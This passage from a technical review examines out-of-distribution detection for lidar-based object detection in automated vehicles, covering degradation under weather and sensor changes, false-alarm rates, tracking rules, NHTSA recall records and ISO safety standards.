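| Snow | 37.4 | 18.9 | 27.0 |
| Motion blur | 27.1 | 27.3 | 12.8 |
| Crosstalk between lidars | 25.7 | 31.6 | 8.3 |
| Incomplete echoes | 26.2 | 22.3 | 20.9 |

Fog cuts the mAP of all three detectors by more than half. Snow cuts CenterPoint's mAP by two thirds but PointPillars' by only a fifth. Crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up another lidar's pulses, nearly disables BEVFusion-L, a lidar-only detector, while CenterPoint keeps more than half of its performance. CenterPoint's result under crosstalk drops from 31.6% to 12.0% when the lidars are mounted in a line across the roof. A measure of how unusual a scan is can't predict the damage by itself, because the damage also depends on the detector and the mounting.

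Li, Kong and colleagues did not include missing beams. Fang and colleagues provide the closest measurement, a change from 64 to 32 beams, but a lidar with a few dead lasers would lose individual rows rather than change its whole scan pattern.

### Scoring the whole scan

The most direct way to recognise an unusual scan is to train a network on ordinary ones. Zhang, Huang, Ang and Rus (2021) did this for rain in *Lidar Degradation Quantification for Autonomous Driving in Rain*. The input is a range image, in which each row is a laser, each column a direction and each value a distance. Their method uses DeepSAD, a one-class network that maps an image x to a vector φ(x) and learns to place ordinary images close to a fixed centre c. In its usual form, the loss for a clear scan is

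‖φ(x) − c‖²

and the loss for a rainy one is a constant times

1 / ‖φ(x) − c‖²

During training, a clear scan at a squared distance of 4 from the centre adds 4 to the loss, while a rainy scan at the same distance adds a quarter of the constant. After training, the distance from the centre is the score. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes rainy scans as sparser, noisier and dimmer, and judges that the method estimates this degradation with considerable accuracy. But the network was trained with examples of rain, so its accuracy on rain doesn't show that it would recognise crosstalk or a tilted sensor.

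An auto-encoder trained on ordinary range images can detect unusual scans without having seen examples of them, because a scan it reconstructs poorly is probably unusual. A normalising flow could instead estimate how probable the scan is. Both methods can miss damaged scans that are simple. For example, an image with most echoes missing is easy to reconstruct, so its reconstruction error may be low.

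Small objects have little effect on any score that averages over the scan. A nuScenes scan has about 34,560 measurements, and the box used in the earlier examples returns 15 points at 10 metres. If the typical error per measurement is 1 and the error on each of the box's points is 100, the box raises the average by only 4%. If a new lidar raises every error from 1 to 1.5, the average rises by 50%. An object would need about 175 points with an error of 100 to raise the average that much, and the rear of a car returns roughly that many at 10 metres.

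A scan score based on average error would stay nearly flat for a crate in the lane but jump after a harmless sensor replacement. Using the highest error instead makes the crate easier to detect, but then a single snowflake can trigger an alarm. A scan-level score can warn that the object scores have become unreliable, but it can't replace them.

### Measurements with a physical meaning

A single anomaly score also doesn't show what has changed in a scan. Simple statistics, such as the distance to the nearest return, can be more informative. In dry weather, that return usually comes from the ground, so mounting the sensor higher increases the distance. For the steepest beam of the nuScenes lidar, it is 3.3 metres when the sensor is 1.7 metres up and 4.3 metres when it is 2.2 metres up. Fog makes the distance much shorter because the lidar detects droplets. An auto-encoder's error might rise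 whether the sensor is raised or fog appears.

Several groups have built weather classifiers from such statistics. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) describes an earlier support vector machine that sorts scans into clear, fog and rain, and extends the idea to estimating the amount of rain. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) uses data from a climate chamber, with fog that limited visibility to between 10 and 100 metres and rain of 15, 33 and 55 millimetres an hour. The number of scattered points was correlated with visibility and rainfall, but heavier rain did not always produce more of them. The paper concludes that these points show how degraded the lidar is but not directly how hard it is raining. For a vehicle, knowing the degradation is more useful than knowing the rainfall. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions*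 (2023) calls for thorough tests of weather classifiers on real data.

Other methods look for the individual points that weather has added. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023), by Piroli and colleagues, applies the energy score to points instead of boxes. The network learns to give low energy to points on solid surfaces and high energy to points from rain, snow, fog or spray. Piroli and colleagues adapted the loss to the large difference in size between the two groups. In later work on rainy conditions, they reported that the method also gave promising results on kinds of weather absent from its training data.

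The share of points labelled as weather could serve as an out-of-distribution score for the whole scan. The labels also show where the weather is, so a program can remove those points before detection, and a detector trained in good weather needs no retraining. This works better than deleting isolated points, because fog and rain often produce dense groups of false points that have close neighbours.

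Weather filters can also delete points from unknown objects. A dark object low on the road returns a few dim points, much as spray does. If the filter removes them, neither a box detector nor a point-level score can recover the object. Tests of weather filters should therefore count the points removed from small hazards in the rain as well as those removed from droplets.

### What adaptation and recalibration can hide

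If the new lidar is known in advance, changing the training scans to match it is effective. Fang and colleagues thinned their 64-beam scans, keeping only the lines closest to those of the new 32-beam lidar, and trained on the result. This raised the mAP of the detector PV-RCNN on the 32-beam lidar from 39.9% to 52.3%, close to the 53.5% reached by a version trained on scans from that lidar. Thinning removed nearly all of the loss from mismatched training scans, but it did not reduce the loss from the new lidar's sparser data.

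In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) aim for networks that work on lidars unknown during training. They merge many scans into a model of the scene and train a segmentation network to predict from a single scan which parts of space are occupied and by what. The network needs no data from the new lidar. They report better results on unseen datasets in some set-ups but not all.

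A few labels from the new vehicle also help. Tanaka and colleagues trained their taxi detector further on 10% of the labelled bus data, and its mAP rose from 53.1% to 61.8%. Further training changes the detector, so an OOD score fitted to its old features, such as a Mahalanobis distance or an added classifier, would have to be fitted again.

Training on a detector's output instead of human labels is cheaper but less reliable. When Tanaka and colleagues used labels from a larger model, mAP fell slightly, to 52.0%. *CL3D* (Peng, Zhu and Ma, 2022) reports good results between spinning and solid-state lidars with a more elaborate method, which compares object shapes and motion to decide how far to trust each automatic label. Any such method can reinforce errors on unknown objects. If a stroller is automatically labeled as a pedestrian, further training makes the detector more confident in the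 mistake. If the stroller is left unlabeled, the detector learns to treat it as background. Accuracy on known classes could improve in both cases.

The simplest remedy is to keep the detector unchanged and move the threshold until it again accepts 95% of known objects. In the example with two bell curves, this fully restores the original performance because the new lidar raised all scores equally. But if the new lidar raises only the scores of known objects, because sparse cars look less familiar while strollers already looked strange, the reset threshold still flags 5% of known objects but only 25% of unknown ones, down from 63%. Someone who checks only the false alarms would conclude that the recalibration had worked. Detecting the loss requires labelled unknown objects recorded with the new lidar, which few developers have.

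Continuous recalibration carries the same risk in bad weather. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) studies image classifiers whose data change partway through, and tracks how long a threshold updated with human feedback takes to bring false positives back below 5%. A vehicle that updated its threshold this way in fog would soon stop flagging ordinary cars. In the simulated fog of Li, Kong and colleagues, this would leave CenterPoint's mAP for cars at 23% instead of 56%, and would remove the unusual number of flags that might have revealed the problem.

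## Using the flag in a vehicle and in a safety argument

To use an OOD score in a vehicle, a developer must choose a threshold and decide what the vehicle should do when a score exceeds it. Most papers use the threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, and Kösel and colleagues also give it as an example for practical use. This threshold is convenient for comparing methods, but a vehicle produces detections many times a second, so even a small share of wrong flags soon becomes a large number.

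### The alarm rate

Suppose a detector reports 15 known objects per scan, the OOD score wrongly flags 5% of them, and the lidar produces 10 scans per second. The system would then raise 0.75 false flags per scan, or 7.5 per second. Fifteen objects is a realistic number. The nuScenes validation scenes average 34 labelled known objects per annotated frame, and CenterPoint had a matching detection for 45% of known objects in the nuScenes test by Soum-Fontez and colleagues. Multiplying the two gives about 15 detected objects per frame.

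A developer could instead start from an alarm rate that passengers would tolerate. The example vehicle makes 540,000 detections of known objects per hour, so one false flag an hour means wrongly flagging one in 540,000. The nuScenes validation scenes contain too few objects to confirm such a rate. Even if a method raised no false flags on the 204,528 known objects, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-flag rate would be about 3/204,528, or about eight false flags an hour. That limit is also valid only if errors are independent, and many of the labels belong to the same object in successive frames.

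The right threshold depends on the response as well. With r again as the ratio of known to unknown objects (about 45 in nuScenes), let C_f be the cost of responding to a known object and C_m the cost of ignoring an unknown one. Responding to a score s is worthwhile if

p(s | unknown) / p(s | known) > r · C_f / C_m

The left side is how many times more common the score is among unknown objects than among known ones. If ignoring an unknown object is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the ratio only has to exceed 0.045, so the vehicle should slow down even for a score that is more typical of known objects. If a needless emergency stop is a tenth as bad as ignoring the object, the ratio has to exceed 4.5. These figures are invented, but they show why slowing down and emergency stops can't share one threshold.

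### Requiring several flags in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to track each object and raise an alarm only after five flags in a row. If errors were independent from scan to scan, the chance of five false flags in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The vehicle would then have about one false alarm every six hours.

But the errors are not independent. The mail truck that Kösel and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged has the same unusual body in every scan. Merging scans increases the dependence. If a detector merges ten scans from a 20 Hz lidar and produces boxes 10 times a second, two successive inputs share eight of their ten scans.

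The next table shows how quickly the benefit disappears as a wrongly flagged object becomes more likely to be flagged again in the next scan. The overall share of false flags stays at 5% throughout.

| Chance that a false flag repeats | New false alarms after five flags in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | one every 6 hours |
| 20% | one every 104 seconds |
| 50% | one every 4 seconds |
| 90% | one every 2 seconds |

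When errors are permanent, the rule only delays each alarm by 0.4 seconds. If 5% of known objects always look odd and each object stays in view for ten seconds, the vehicle meets a new odd-looking object every 13 seconds.

The rule also delays correct alarms. If the score flagged a real unknown object in 63% of scans, independently each time, five flags in a row would take 2.5 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 34 metres. Requiring three flags in the last five scans is better. Under the same assumption, 73% of unknown objects and 0.12% of known ones would meet that rule in a given five scans, while only 10% of unknown objects would be flagged in all five.

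### What has been measured over time

No published study appears to have measured how often a lidar OOD score falsely flags the same object in more than one frame. The nuScenes labels would allow this measurement, since they identify each object across frames.

The closest work, *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), monitors a frozen CenterPoint detector for missed objects. It summarises each channel of the detector's feature maps with five statistics: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network uses these to predict whether the detector has missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the vehicle. On nuScenes, using four frames spread over 1.5 seconds instead of one raised AUROC from 68.6% to 70.4%. At the threshold that catches 95% of frames with a miss, the false-alarm rate on frames without a miss fell from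 81.8% to 75.9%.

The monitor would therefore raise an alarm most of the time. About 18% of its alarms would be correct, barely better than the 15% for an alarm that was always on. Yatbaz and colleagues call the study preliminary and present the monitor as a supplementary signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

The small gain from extra frames suggests that successive frames contain much of the same information. If the scores were normally distributed and four frames gave independent evidence of equal quality, AUROC would rise from 68.6% to about 83%. Part of the shortfall may instead occur because the detector can miss different objects at different moments. In a separate experiment, predicting misses half a second ahead worked about as well as detecting current ones, which Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge may be partly because errors persist.

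Tracking works better against errors that come and go between frames. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that produced 51 tracks, three of them false. All three came from vegetation while the researchers were shaking the sensor to imitate wind. The system's average probability that the object existed stayed below 35% for the false tracks and above 50% for the real ones. This separates the two groups cleanly, but with only three false tracks the evidence is limited. The probability also measures only whether an object exists, so it would not flag a real object of an unfamiliar type, such as a mail truck.

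Long track histories also help with weak detections. *RobMOT* (2024) combines a track's current detection score with its past certainty, so the tracker can confirm a distant or half-hidden object that scores low but appears consistently. For camera images, *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (2023) tracks unknown road obstacles and drops every track shorter than ten frames to reduce false positives. The delay does no harm because the method searches recorded drives.

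An unknown object may also be harder to track than a known one. *MambaTrack3D* (2025) cites work by Tian and colleagues, who found that current trackers perform significantly worse when they have to track objects regardless of class. If the tracker loses the object and starts a new track, the count of consecutive flags restarts at zero.

### Checking with a camera or radar

A different kind of sensor makes partly different errors, so it should be a better check than another scan from the same lidar. If the lidar and camera scores each flagged 5% of known objects, and their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.25% of those objects. The real share would be higher because some known objects, such as a mail truck, may look odd in both sensors' data.

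It is probably more useful to check whether something solid is there. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in the dark, although cardboard and foam reflect it poorly. A positive result from radar or a camera should strengthen the response, but a negative one shouldn't automatically cancel it, especially if it comes from a camera at night. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that adding sensors only to monitor a detector isn't always worth the cost.

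### Slowing, steering and asking for help

The response should depend on where the object is and where it could go. The vehicle only needs to keep tracking a flagged statue on the pavement, but a flagged dog there may run into the road, so the vehicle should slow down and leave more room. If the object is in the lane, the vehicle has to stop or go round it, unless it can establish that driving over it is safe. Limiting alarms to objects near the planned path also reduces the alarm rate. If only three of the 15 known objects are near the path, false alarms fall from 7.5 to 1.5 a second.

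A vehicle often has little time to wait for repeated flags. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car needs 32 metres to stop with gentle braking (3 m/s²) and 12 metres with hard braking (8 m/s²), not counting system delays. The small box from the earlier examples returns five points only within 17 metres of the nuScenes lidar. If the car waits another 0.4 seconds for five flags, it travels more than 5 of those metres and has slightly less than the 12 it needs for a hard stop. A vehicle should therefore slow gently at the first flag near its path and keep the five-flag rule for stronger responses.

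An object labelled "unknown" still needs an accurate box. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, an error of 2 metres can move an object from the middle of the lane to outside it, yet Soum-Fontez and colleagues' evaluation would still count such a box as a match. The box's size also matters, because the planner uses it to check whether the vehicle fits through the remaining gap. CenterPoint learned its sizes from known classes, so it would be safer for the planner to keep clear of all the lidar points on the object as well as the predicted box.

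Steering around the object creates a new risk if another vehicle is alongside. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the self-driving company Avride reported that its software could steer abruptly in response to a developing traffic conflict without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane. The remedy restricts sideways manoeuvres and blocks lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict. Avride does not link the defect to unknown objects, but the same restriction makes sense for them.

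A vehicle can also ask a remote operator for help, usually after it has slowed or stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Remote guidance then helped it reverse out of the scene, but had not prevented it from entering. Zoox stated that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

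### Collisions and near misses in official records

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) is the clearest recent record of collisions with less common objects, in this case chains and gates. It covers Waymo's recall of software on 1,212 vehicles. The report refers to seven collisions with chains or gates that NHTSA had cited and nine more with similar barriers that Waymo reported. Nobody was injured. Waymo attributed the collisions to how the system detected or responded to the object, and left the field for the cause as "not reported". The report therefore doesn't show whether the detector missed the objects, mislabeled them, or detected them before the planner failed to stop.

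NHTSA opened its investigation in 2024 after 22 incidents, which also included collisions with parked vehicles and possible traffic violations, and closed it in July 2025. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency had described some of the objects as "clearly visible". An object can be clearly visible to a person and still be absent from a detector's training classes, but the agency did not draw that conclusion.

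A more recent investigation covers vehicles running Avride's software with an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. Some videos show vehicles striking stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA questions how competently the system responds to such objects and does not mention unfamiliarity as a cause.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle detected potentially impassable flood water and drove on at reduced speed. Because the vehicle had already detected the water, a more accurate OOD score would not have changed its response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from roads at high risk of flooding.

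Familiar objects can also form an unfamiliar situation. In May 2026, seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. An out-of-distribution score for individual objects could have been normal for every cone and still missed the problem. The new software reduces speed when the vehicle detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is a sensible response to an uncertain flag.

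### Does the vehicle need to know that an object is new?

A vehicle can avoid a mattress by detecting something solid in its path, without recognising the mattress as novel. This is a good argument for putting general obstacle detection first, using lidar, radar and cameras to mark occupied space without identifying what is there. The argument is strongest for objects already in the lane. If the detector labels a stroller as a pedestrian, the vehicle should brake anyway, so an OOD score may add little. A score assigned to boxes adds nothing when the detector produces no box.

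The accident records are consistent with this view, since they describe failures to avoid things, though they are too vague to confirm it.

Obstacle detection can discard low hazards when it removes the road surface. It can also pick up steam, spray and tall grass, which return lidar points, and a vehicle that stopped for all of them would be unusable. Knowing what an object is helps the vehicle decide whether to stop for it and predict how it will move. If a high OOD score indicates that a detected "pedestrian" may be something else, such as a large dog, the planner can avoid relying on a pedestrian's usual motion.

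General obstacle detection probably matters more than the OOD score for deciding whether to brake for something in the lane. The score is more useful for objects that might enter the lane and for choosing which recordings people should examine.

### What the standards ask

The older automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) identifies two kinds of inadequacy under ISO 21448:2022, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. Both could contribute to a missed stroller if the requirements omitted strollers and the lidar returned only three points from it.

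According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), the 2019 draft of the standard sorts situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Developers have to reduce the unsafe situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs outside the training distribution as an example of unknown unsafe situations.

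That example can mislead because "unknown" means unknown to the developer in the standard, but outside the detector's training classes in OOD research. Once a developer has listed strollers as a hazard, a stroller is a known situation even if the detector has no class for it. Benchmarks built from held-out classes therefore mostly test hazards that are known in the standard's sense.

Developers also have to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as bad weather or poor reflections, and assess their effects. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the draft lists aspects of perception to test but does not specify the tests. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) applies the process to neural networks and identifies driving in environments unlike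 the training data as a major hazard.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 requires an argument that the system is safe enough to release, followed by monitoring in the field, including checks on the original estimate of the remaining risk. The developer could use OOD flags to select scans for people to review. To find objects the detector never put a box around, the developer also needs records of collisions, hard braking and requests for remote help.

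A developer normally approves a system for particular roads, speeds and weather, called its operational design domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that an automated vehicle must also enforce these limits, and an alarm for the whole scan could help it do so. However, *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) notes that data can differ from the training data inside the domain as well as outside it. A mattress on an approved road in clear weather is an example inside the domain.

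ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers training data, testing, the safety argument and measures during operation. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues ahead of a full standard. Like ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a process and does not prescribe a particular OOD score or a minimum AUROC.

### What a benchmark score can support

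A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for a machine-learning component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking. The safety case builds on the SOTIF process and on AMLAS, a method for arguing that machine-learning components are safe. A benchmark result can support only narrow claims in such an argument.

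| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One score separates known from unknown objects better than another | A benchmark with the same detector and matched objects |
| The score works on this vehicle | Labelled known and unknown objects recorded with its own lidar and mounting |
| False alarms are rare enough | Long continuous drives in the operating area, with the final threshold and tracking rule |
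| The system finds the hazards that occur there | Tests that count objects without boxes, and field data on which hazards occur |
| The vehicle avoids unknown objects safely | Tests of the whole vehicle, from sensor to brakes, including the risk to following traffic |

To show with 95% confidence that the whole vehicle avoids at least 95% of a given range of hazards, a developer needs 59 independent trials without a failure. Showing that it avoids at least 99%, with the same confidence, takes 299. Repeated scans of one crate aren't independent trials, and success with crates provides little evidence about hanging chains.

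Soum-Fontez and colleagues describe their added classifier as feasible for real vehicles because it takes only a few milliseconds to run. However, they conclude that current performance in detecting unknown objects is "far from" what deployment would require.

Evidence collected before a software change may not apply after it. Waymo completed a software fix for vehicles passing stopped school buses in November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date. In November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. School buses are a common hazard, and the agency has not attributed the incidents to unfamiliar objects, but a change to an OOD threshold or tracking rule would also need to be checked on the road afterwards.
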